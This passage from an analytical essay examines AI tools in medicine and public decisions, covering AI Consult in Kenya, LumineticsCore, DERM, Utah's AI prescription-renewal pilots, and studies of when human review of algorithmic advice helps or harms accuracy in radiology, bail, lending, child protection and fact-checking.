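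Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reverses the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, unassisted officers saw 585 patients and assisted officers saw 90, while at another, unassisted officers saw 401 and assisted officers saw 1,088. The adjusted estimate amounts to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

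The records did improve. A panel of Kenyan family doctors rated 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with AI. But officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so part of this gain may come from text the model wrote.

The same panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Since officers rejected the advice outright in 232 cases, at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from officers who had followed some or all of it, and a count of overrides would have missed these.

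These figures measure agreement, so comparing the trial's two groups gives better evidence of the model's influence. Among patients with a fever of 38°C or more, 76% received antibiotics in the AI group and 79% in the other group. Chance could easily explain that difference, so the trial did not detect an effect of the model's advice on antibiotic prescribing for these patients.

AI Consult was at least cheap. The model cost $0.04 per patient, and antibiotic spending fell by about $0.15 per patient, although these figures exclude installation and support. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events would require more than 100,000 patients. The tool also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A newer one would probably give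 better advice, but this would help only to the extent that officers acted on it.

### An eye exam with nobody reading the image

LumineticsCore, which the FDA authorised in April 2018 under its earlier name, IDx-DR, tests people with diabetes for retinopathy. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes, and the software checks whether the pictures are good enough. It then gives one of two results, without anyone needing to interpret the photographs: either the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should be referred to an eye specialist, or the result is negative and the patient should be tested again in 12 months.

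The software's maker had to show that it was accurate in the places that would use it. Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary-care sites and compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which used more detailed images. They had set targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity in advance. The software reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, and it produced a result for 96% of the participants the reading centre could assess.

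An accuracy trial is a more complete test here than it would be for AI Consult. No clinician reviews the result before the recommendation, so the software's error rates are also those of the screening decision. For an advisory tool, an accuracy trial measures only the errors in the advice, and the Kenyan trial shows how much these can differ from the errors in clinicians' decisions.

LumineticsCore still depends on a clinic to arrange the referral and on the patient to turn up. It is authorised only for a narrow task, in adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. A negative result doesn't rule out glaucoma, which a specialist examining the same eye might have noticed.

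### Taking away the dermatologist's second read

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, helps sort patients whom family doctors have urgently referred for suspected skin cancer. Staff photograph the mark with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. If DERM classifies it as benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice on what to watch for. If DERM finds possible cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely. Hospitals can also have a dermatologist check the benign results, a step the health service calls a second read.

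DERM is selective automation only when there is no second read, because the second read means a dermatologist reviews every case. The software and its regulatory approval (a European class III mark, for the highest-risk devices) are the same either way.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on treatments and technology, approved DERM in May 2025 for three years of conditional use. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows use without a second read if several conditions are met. Hospitals must monitor accuracy, and the company must confirm every year that it is collecting the evidence NICE asked for. A professional must still review patients with black or brown skin. One of the main studies had no black participants and another had only 1%, so the reassuring results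 come mostly from white patients. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and kept the recommendations.

The evidence for DERM's accuracy is good but has gaps. In the company's own data from the health service, DERM caught 97% of cancers and 95% of melanomas. Those data covered 85,955 skin lesions, but only 27,747 had been assessed with a recent version and had outcomes usable for calculating sensitivity. In one comparison, DERM caught 94% of cancers and remote dermatologists caught 97%. In another, DERM caught 96% and dermatologists who saw the patient in person caught 93.8%. The margins of error overlapped in both comparisons, and neither study formally tested whether DERM and the dermatologists were equivalent.

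NICE's figures also allow a rough estimate of the second read's effect. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, so 1,000 patients include about 60 with cancer. If DERM catches 95% of them, it wrongly clears three. A second read raises the share caught to about 98%, which means catching roughly two of those three. At a specificity of 70%, DERM also correctly clears 658 of the 940 patients without cancer. In one study at two hospital trusts, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharges. At that rate, they would send some 260 to 330 people back to the urgent pathway to find the two cancers.

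A hospital that keeps the second read on those terms is treating a missed cancer as well over 100 times as bad as an unnecessary urgent review. That may be right for a melanoma. The estimate combines figures from different studies, and some of the returned patients probably needed a dermatologist for another reason, since DERM recognises only a few kinds of benign growth. The company charges £17 for its own second read, so checking all 661 discharges would cost about £11,000, not counting the extra appointments.

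In *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, NHS England advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read and says they can move to autonomous use once they have confidence in how DERM works locally. It also wants patients to give informed consent. Skin Analytics, which makes DERM, reports in *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* that updated guidance in December 2025 went further and recommended that hospitals move to autonomous use, though the company has an obvious interest in reading the guidance that way. Neither document gives a number for "confidence", so one hospital might stop second reads after a month and another might never stop.

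### Utah's prescriptions, in three stages

Utah has signed contracts that provide for medical software to move from advising to deciding. The state can suspend some of its rules for a company that wants to test AI under supervision. It signed such an agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, whose software renews existing prescriptions, and the service opened to patients in January 2026.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed despite its title, describes how the software renews prescriptions. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't prescribe a new drug, change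 a dose or renew a controlled substance.

Under the original terms, a doctor would check every approval for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would review every decision afterwards. After that, they would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The table uses Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation and applies to renewals that the software approves.

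| Stage | A doctor checks before the pharmacy gets it | A doctor checks afterwards | No doctor checks | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | – | 0% | 5 |
| Two | 0% | 100% | 0% | 7 |
| Three | 0% | 5–10% | 90–95% | about 8 |

Most of the change in who decides comes between stages one and two, when the software's approval alone becomes enough to release the drug. Doctors still read as many cases at stage two as before, and their workload falls only at stage three. Anyone who measured automation by doctors' hours would therefore date it one stage too late.

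Reviewing renewals after the fact still has some value. A doctor who finds a bad renewal the next day can phone the patient, who may have taken only one of 90 tablets. Checking only a sample protects far fewer patients. If the software makes one dangerous error in 1,000 renewals and doctors check a random tenth of them, they have only a 10% chance of checking the one with the error.

The early stages can't rule out rare errors either. When reviewers find no dangerous error in n cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, which is 1.2% after 250 cases and 0.24% after 1,250. Utah later tightened the first stage. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions and the state's approval before it can advance. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes. If those are the groups,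 doctors would check at least 2,250 renewals in advance instead of 250.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state declined, saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That addresses the objection to stage one but not to later stages. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits yet, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

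Use has been modest. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites figures obtained by Utah journalists showing that patients made 2,317 requests from January to September and the AI completed fewer than 600. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The agreement rate could be high because the software handles only the easy requests, which is what a cautious system should do at first.

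Utah's newer agreement with Nolla Health goes further by letting the software diagnose mild acne and issue a first prescription, for creams and gels only. At first, two doctors must independently approve each prescription. The company can apply to replace this with weekly review after prescriptions are issued, once doctors and software agree at least 95% of the time and the software has missed none of its mandatory stopping points across hundreds of cases. Later, doctors check at least 10% each month. A severe adverse event triggers an immediate return to full human review.

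Agreement between doctors and the software is a slightly awkward requirement, because a doctor who signs everything unread agrees 100% of the time. Token review would therefore move a company to the next stage faster. Having two independent doctors should help, provided that at least one of them reads carefully.

Every prescription in these pilots carries a licensed doctor's name, even at the later stages. In Doctronic's case, Utah has agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the software handled. The doctor thus keeps formal authority over a decision they may never have seen. Utah can waive only its own rules, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

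### Who sees the case, what counts as proof, and who pays

DERM decides for patients it clears without a second read, but only advises on those it sends to a dermatologist. Doctronic's software advised on renewals at stage one and would decide the same renewals at stage two, with no need to change its code. A useful description of either system therefore has to state which cases a clinician sees and whether the clinician sees them before anything happens.

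Authorities tend to demand more evidence for software that decides than for software that advises. Exempt decision support in the United States needs no FDA review, whereas LumineticsCore had to meet accuracy targets, DERM has to keep gathering data, and the Utah companies have to match doctors' decisions. Yet AI Consult, which only advises, is the only one of these systems with a large randomized trial of patients' health described here, and Kenya's medical device regulator had decided it was outside its remit. An accuracy target makes sense for software that decides, but it can't show whether earlier referrals save sight or easier renewals keep people on their medicine.

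The two kinds of software are also paid for differently. An advisory tool usually adds to the running costs of a clinic that still has to pay the clinician, as Penda's does at four cents a patient. A company whose software replaces a clinician's reading can charge for the reading. American doctors have had a separate billing code for autonomous retinal exams since 2021, and Medicare's fee for it includes nothing for a doctor's work. DERM costs the health service £30 per referral, and the company's second read would add more than half that amount. In Utah the patient pays. A Doctronic renewal costs $4, compared with $39 for a video visit with one of its doctors, and *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla starts at $4.99 a month. A $4 fee doesn't cover many minutes of a doctor's time, so the price makes sense only if most renewals eventually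 reach stage three.

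## When human review improves on the machine's decision

The usual argument for human review is that extra information can't hurt someone who uses it correctly. A doctor who sees an AI's estimate can ignore it or copy it. A doctor who always knew which to do would be at least as accurate as the AI or the doctor alone. Combining the estimate with their own judgment could sometimes make them more accurate than both, a result called complementarity.

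*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives an example of how large the benefit can be. One person in 1,000 has a disease. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, because there are so many healthy people that most flags are false. Two flags on the same patient raise it to 83%. A hospital that treats patients only when the chance of disease is at least 80% would never treat anyone on a single flag. If it used both, then among 100,000 people it would treat 49 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly treat about 10 of the 99,900 who aren't.

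The argument is sound, but the condition "uses it correctly" is hard to meet. The doctor has to know how reliable the AI is, how reliable their own judgment is, and how much the two rely on the same evidence. Few people know all of that, and shared evidence is especially easy to overlook.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has an even chance of having a disease, and a positive blood test raises the doctor's estimate to 75%. The positive result triples the odds, from 1:1 to 3:1. The hospital's AI uses only the same blood test, and its estimate is also 75%.

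The chance of disease is still 75%, since nobody has learned anything new. But a doctor who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence will triple the odds again, giving 9 to 1, or 90%.

That matters if the treatment has severe side effects. Suppose a needless treatment costs $4,000 and an untreated case costs $1,000, so treatment is worthwhile only if the probability of disease is above 80%. At 75%, treating costs $1,000 on average and holding off costs $750. A doctor who would correctly have held off without the AI now treats, which makes the decision $250 worse on average even though the AI's estimate was perfectly calibrated.

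This mistake is called correlation neglect. The error is larger when the disease is rare, because the test result must then be much stronger evidence to bring the probability to 75%. If the starting probability was 10%, the test multiplied the odds by 27, and counting it twice raises the doctor's estimate to almost 99%.

If the AI had used a different test of the same quality, with unrelated errors, 90% would have been the right answer. The screen could look identical in both cases, so a doctor can only tell them apart by knowing what went into the AI's estimate.

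### How much overlap is too much

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* expresses the benefit of advice as a difference:

gain from advice = value of the AI's new information − loss from misusing it.

The value of new information is how much it would improve the decisions of a person who used it perfectly, beyond what they could achieve with what they already knew. The loss is how much worse a real user's decisions are than that perfect user's. Advice makes a person's decisions worse when the loss is larger than the value of the information.

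Both amounts depend on information overlap. In the paper's model, the doctor knows some clues from a pool of separate clues, and the AI uses some from the same pool. If the AI uses 100 clues and the doctor knows 67 of them, overlap is 67%. The doctor correctly judges how good each source is, but treats the two sets of clues as if they had none in common.

The table applies the model's formulas to a doctor and an AI who are equally well informed, using the settings from the paper's own illustrations. The figures are percentages of the doctor's average squared error when working alone.

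| Information overlap | Gain from new information | Loss from double-counting | Net effect of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 16% | 3% | Error falls by 13% |
| 67% | 9% | 5% | Error falls by 4% |
| 85% | 4% | 8% | Error rises by 4% |

When overlap is below 50%, even a weak AI helps. The doctor with advice is the most accurate until the AI is much better informed than the doctor. At 45% overlap, the AI alone becomes the most accurate once it has about one and a half times as much information as the doctor.

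When the AI's information overlaps moderately with the doctor's, a weak AI does harm because its advice mostly repeats what the doctor already knows. At 67% overlap, the advice helps only once the AI has about 0.7 times as much information as the doctor, and at 1.1 times, decisions are better if the AI makes them alone. The doctor and the AI do better together than either does alone only in the rather narrow range between those two levels.

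When overlap is high, having the doctor decide with the AI's advice is never the best choice. Whichever of the two is better informed should decide alone. In these settings, high overlap starts at 75%. The boundary is lower for a doctor who knows little beyond the base rate and higher for an expert.

A more capable AI doesn't necessarily reduce overlap. If it extracts more clues from the same records, the doctor will already know roughly the same share of them. Overlap falls if the AI gets information the doctor can't see, or if its developers train it to predict what doctors miss. In this model, a doctor who combined the information perfectly would never be less accurate than the AI alone, however good the AI became. Full automation is therefore more accurate only when doctors misuse the information, although it could be cheaper even when they don't.

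### What early experiments found on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower accuracy when the AI was more accurate. Combining people with AI worked less well for making decisions than for tasks in which people created something.

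This pattern fits the idea that reviewers improve a decision only when they can add something the machine lacks. But it's a poor guide to how often review works today, because the experiments predate current models and AI has since overtaken people on many of the tasks. Such trials also tend to be short, as Wang and Baiocchi's review showed, so people have little chance to learn when a machine is likely to be wrong.

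An average over such different experiments also can't show whether reviewers failed because they had nothing to add or because they misused the advice. To separate those explanations, researchers need an experiment that varies the reviewers' information and the AI's advice independently.

### Radiologists with and without advice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's hospital system. For each X-ray, they gave the probability of various abnormalities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

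The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray. In other cases they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history contained vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes. The AI, a 2019 research model called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays but never used clinical history, so the radiologists could have information that the model lacked.

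One group of 33 radiologists read each patient's X-ray under all four conditions, waiting at least two weeks between readings to forget the earlier ones. Another group of 35 read each X-ray first without the AI and then with it. These repeated readings show how each radiologist's judgment of the same X-ray changed.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with those of five experienced chest specialists who had both the X-ray and the patient's history. A condition counted as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. "Accuracy" here therefore means agreement with these specialists, who could all be wrong. The main results held under several other ways of setting the standard.

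The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 out of 1 for discrimination, and an ideal combination of the AI and a radiologist would have scored slightly more, 0.88.

In practice the advice had no detectable effect on the radiologists' average accuracy, even though their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. They also took about 4% longer per patient. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, did help, reducing the average distance from the specialists' verdict by 4%.

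The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. Advice improved accuracy when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, but reduced it when the probability was in the middle of the range. It helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had been confident that the condition was absent less accurate, as they had usually been right.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to their own assessment and to the AI's evidence. On a scale where 1 is the correct weight, the radiologists gave their own assessment 0.88 and the AI's evidence only 0.26. Giving the AI too little weight is called automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. The radiologists also behaved as though the AI's evidence were independent of their own, even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

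Automation neglect can't explain the harm by itself, because someone who updates their estimate too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth than someone who doesn't update it at all. It can also reduce the error from double-counting. With these weights, the doctor in the blood-test example would end at 78% instead of 90%, and would correctly hold off treatment. But the same doctor would disregard most of the information in evidence that really was new.

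Double-counting can push people in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition is present in 20% of patients, a radiologist puts one patient's probability at 10%, and the AI's estimate is 50%. Compared with the 20% base rate, the AI's estimate is evidence for disease that quadruples the odds, even though 50% may look neutral. Suppose also that the estimate was based on a shadow the radiologist had seen and dismissed after reading the patient's history. The AI's estimate then adds no information, so the radiologist should stay at 10%. With the estimated weights, they go to about 17%.

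Agarwal and colleagues grouped the readings by the predicted effect of double-counting. In about 25% of readings, radiologists would still move the right way without overshooting, and advice brought them 9.5 percentage points closer to the specialists' verdict. In 22.5%, they would move the wrong way, and advice took them 4.2 points further from that verdict. In the remaining half, they might overshoot, and advice took them 3.2 points further away. Weighted by frequency, these effects nearly cancel out.

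Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that they fear lawsuits and so readily raise a probability but hesitate to lower it. A rule of always reporting the higher number also fitted the data worse.

Advice improved the accuracy of only 48% of the radiologists, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones. In a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people also underweighted the AI's advice, and they put in less effort when the AI was confident.

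Given how the radiologists used the advice, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. That conclusion depends on radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes. The participants saw 50 worked examples beforehand, but the experiment wasn't designed to test long-term training or experience. A department that regularly showed its radiologists where the AI had misled them might get better results.

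A newer AI wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either. It would read X-rays better, but the radiologist would still see the same X-rays. If it could also read the clinical history, the radiologist would lose their main advantage, and even more of the AI's information would overlap with what the radiologist already has. A better model could then strengthen the case for automation more than the case for advice.

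### Judges who overrule a risk score

Reviewers in field studies have real responsibilities and often years of practice, but these studies are harder to interpret than laboratory ones because most make only one of the two comparisons needed for a full test of complementarity. A full test compares the person and machine working together with the person alone and with the machine alone.

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from American bail decisions. A judge decides whether a defendant goes home before trial, and a released defendant may miss court or commit a crime. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared an algorithm with New York judges who worked without it. They estimated that the algorithm could cut crime by released defendants by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.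 This comparison doesn't show what happens when judges see a risk score and can overrule it.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who could overrule an algorithm's recommendations. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm uses facts such as age and criminal record to recommend whether to release or detain a defendant. Judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% of all its recommendations.

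A judge may overrule the algorithm simply because they think the city should release more people. To avoid mistaking that preference for poor prediction, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had instead released the 80% it rated safest.

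Judges' decisions are hard to compare with an algorithm's because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of them, or 15%, miss court or are rearrested. The algorithm would also release 800, of whom 700 are the same people and 100 are people the judge detained. Among the 700, the misconduct rate was 13%.

The algorithm scores 13% and beats the judge only if the 100 jailed defendants would have behaved like the other 700. The data are most misleading where the judge's extra information was most useful. If the judge jailed those 100 because of a credible threat in the file, for example, perhaps 45 of them would have offended. The algorithm's rate would then be 136 in 800, or 17%, and the judge would be the better predictor.

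This is the selective-outcomes problem. Angelova and colleagues first assumed that no detained defendant would have offended if released, and then that all of them would have. Under these assumptions, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, so without a better method the data would have fit almost any conclusion.

The researchers addressed this by using the court's rota. Defendants arrested at the same time get whichever judge is on duty, so different judges see similar people. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases show what happens when defendants whom stricter judges would have jailed are released. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across the judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

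By this method, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, at the same release rate. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, although that figure has a wide margin of error.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as the weaker judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so restraint doesn't explain their better results, which seem to have come from information the algorithm didn't use. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race.

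The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to jail low-risk people, which didn't detectably improve results. Years of experience didn't predict skill, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

These findings depend on the line being extended correctly and on judges caring only about misconduct, which is all the law there allows them to consider. Both assumptions held up reasonably well. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, and made the assumption about the remaining defendants that most favoured the judges, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Results were similar when they counted only violent rearrests or weighted offences by their cost to society.

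A court could therefore improve its decisions by letting only some judges overrule the algorithm, but choosing them would be difficult. Although a judge's past performance predicts later performance, the estimates for most judges are too imprecise to rank them reliably, and few judges would welcome being ranked.

Overrides also depend on more than what a judge knows. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, presumably because a judge who follows it is less likely to be blamed if the defendant reoffends. A judge might therefore follow advice they disagree with and not use any better information they had.

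### Loans with and without an underwriter

Car loans did not follow the pattern one might expect, in which people do best on complicated cases and machines on simple ones. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studied a lender that randomly assigned applications to human underwriters or an algorithm. In a sample of 140,000 applications, the algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than the underwriters' loans.

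Human underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results got worse, while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. The gap was also wider where an underwriter's interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

A person has more to misjudge in a complicated case, and helps only if they know something relevant that the machine doesn't. The human underwriters worked from the lender's guidelines on how to value factors such as credit score and income, which are easy to give to an algorithm. The experiment compared human underwriting with full automation, so it can't show whether underwriters would have improved the algorithm's decisions by reviewing them.

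Random assignment removes much, but not all, of the difficulty that the bail researchers faced. It makes the two groups of applications alike, but the funded loans in each group can still differ, and a refused applicant never defaults. An underwriter who turned down every risky applicant would have an excellent default rate but might still be bad at predicting default. Profit is a better measure because it also counts the interest earned. The fairest comparison would be profit per application, with refused applications counted as zero.

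### Child protection, where discretion helped

The strongest field evidence in favour of human review comes from a county in Colorado. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomized trial there involving 4,681 children reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers had to decide, often within minutes, which families to investigate, and they could visit only about 30%.

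For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score reflected the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years, which ranged from under 0.5% at the lowest score to 48% at the highest. The algorithm calculated it mainly from the family's past contact with child protection and did not have access to the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud.

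That gave the workers an obvious reason to overrule the score. A child with no history scores low, but state law requires an investigation if the caller clearly describes sexual abuse. A child with a long history scores high, but shouldn't get a visit if the new complaint doesn't amount to abuse or neglect. The workers knew what the score was based on, and their training used examples like these.

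Grimon and Mills measured the results in statewide hospital records. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, about a ninth of the gap between children whom the authorities placed in foster care and those they didn't. The evidence for the fall in the index is fairly weak (p = 0.046), and the researchers had specified the six components in advance but not the index itself.

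The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better which children to investigate within each level of risk. They weren't following the score, since they investigated as many families as before and didn't investigate high-scoring children more often. With the score available, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it. The children whom the teams decided not to investigate also later had somewhat fewer worrying hospital visits.

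The score changed what the teams talked about. Their notes more often mentioned siblings and custody, and, for children with higher scores, whether a problem was new or old. The score probably saved them the work of piecing together a family's history and left more time to ask what had changed. The benefit was greatest in complex cases, including those where workers had said they were unsure. An auditor who compared only investigation rates would have missed this benefit, because the rates were almost the same at high and low scores, and might have concluded that the county had wasted its money.

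This success seems to conflict with the theory of overlap. The workers could look up nearly everything the algorithm used, so overlap should have been very high and the advice useless or worse. But people don't necessarily have in mind everything they could look up, particularly when they have only a few minutes per family. The workers also knew that the score left out the allegation, so they had less reason to count the same evidence twice. The radiologists knew what their AI used too, but it used the same image they were looking at, and they couldn't easily tell which part of its estimate was new.

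*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a second trial, covering 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors did follow the score to some extent. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others, and later reports of maltreatment fell. So a score can help either by shifting decisions towards high-risk children or by changing how people look at each case. Neither trial found that the score widened racial disparities, although the Colorado sample included only about 170 Black children.

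Both trials compared people who had a score with people who didn't. Complementarity also requires people with the score to do better than the score alone. Grimon and Mills couldn't test that directly because letting an algorithm decide by itself was legally and practically impossible. They instead estimated how the algorithm would have done and concluded that the teams probably did better, which is plausible given how much the allegation matters. But hospital records show only what happened to a child under the decision the team made, so for a child nobody visited, the researchers have to estimate what a visit would have prevented.

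## Dividing cases between the machine and the human

A machine can be more accurate than a person on average and still be worse on some cases. Sending each case to whichever is more likely to get it right would be more accurate than using either for everything, but someone has to sort the cases before knowing the answers. A machine that gives reliable probabilities offers a way to sort them.

### The delegation rule

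Suppose software estimates the probability x that a statement is true, and the estimate is calibrated. If the software decides alone, it calls the statement true when x is above 50% and false when x is below 50%. It is then right with probability

max(x, 1 − x),

which is 90% when x is 0.9 or 0.1, and no better than a coin toss when x is 0.5.

Now suppose the software shows x to a person, who decides. Let V(x) be the probability that this person gets the answer right. To get the most right answers,

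delegate the case if V(x) > max(x, 1 − x), and otherwise automate it.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky call V(x) a sufficient statistic. It combines what people know, how hard they look and how badly they misuse the advice, so a designer can apply the rule without separating the three factors.

People who used the estimate perfectly would never do worse than the software, so their V(x) would be at least max(x, 1 − x) for every x. Under the rule, accuracy is a reason to automate a case only where people would make the software's answer worse.

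The shape of V also determines how precise the advice should be. Suppose half the delegated statements have an x of 0.4 and half have 0.6. The software could show each number or report "about 50%" for all of them. Exact numbers give an accuracy halfway between V(0.4) and V(0.6), while the vague message gives V(0.5). If V is convex, meaning its graph curves upwards like a bowl, exact numbers are never worse. But if people stop checking when the software reports high confidence, V may not be convex, and vaguer advice may work better.

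All this assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. When they see "70%", they must be equally accurate whether every statement behind it has an x of 0.7, or half have 0.5 and half have 0.9. That can't be exactly true when people and software share information, so the assumption needed a test. In the extreme case, a person with all the software's information would be right every time if "50%" covered a mixture of certainly true and certainly false statements, but would be guessing if every statement had an x of 0.5.

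### Testing the rule on fact-checkers

Agarwal and colleagues used 41,969 statements based on Wikipedia, of which 65% were true. They asked GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, whether each statement was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave each answer. They sorted these probabilities into 200 groups and replaced each one with the share of statements in its group that were true. Unlike GPT-4o, the participants had internet access.

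The first stage, in July 2024, had 1,501 people in the United States each judge 30 statements. They saw GPT-4o's probability and a link to a Google search, then gave their own probability. They earned 35 cents for every correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

Participants got 73.5% of the statements right, and GPT-4o alone would have got 73.3%, but which was more accurate depended on x. When x was 0.5, participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, participants would have done better by copying GPT-4o. The rule therefore delegates statements to humans when x is between 0.33 and 0.69.

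The participants' main failing was overconfidence in what they had worked out for themselves. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. By the researchers' estimate, curing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting participants to give GPT-4o's estimate its proper weight would have added only 0.1. (The radiologists who read X-rays with AI had a different problem, since they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight.)

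The second stage, in September 2024, tested five policies on 2,000 new participants. Each person judged eight statements under every policy, in random order. The time in the table is an average over all statements, counting those that GPT-4o decided as zero.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the statements, and show people the estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
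| Divide the statements, and hide the estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three coarse estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything without an estimate | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

Dividing the statements and showing people the estimate beat full automation by 1.6 points and having people decide everything with advice by 2.6 points. The predictions were all within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people working without an estimate, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements GPT-4o was sure about were also somewhat easier for people.

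Once GPT-4o had decided the high-confidence statements, showing people its estimates for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Those estimates were fairly close to 50%, so people learned little from them. Hiding them even saved labour, because the best division without advice sends people a narrower range of statements, those with estimates from about 0.40 to 0.67. An organisation that can automate may therefore get nearly all the benefit from sorting alone. But if a person has to decide every case, showing the estimate adds about 3.5 points, and a crude version with three levels works as well as an exact percentage.

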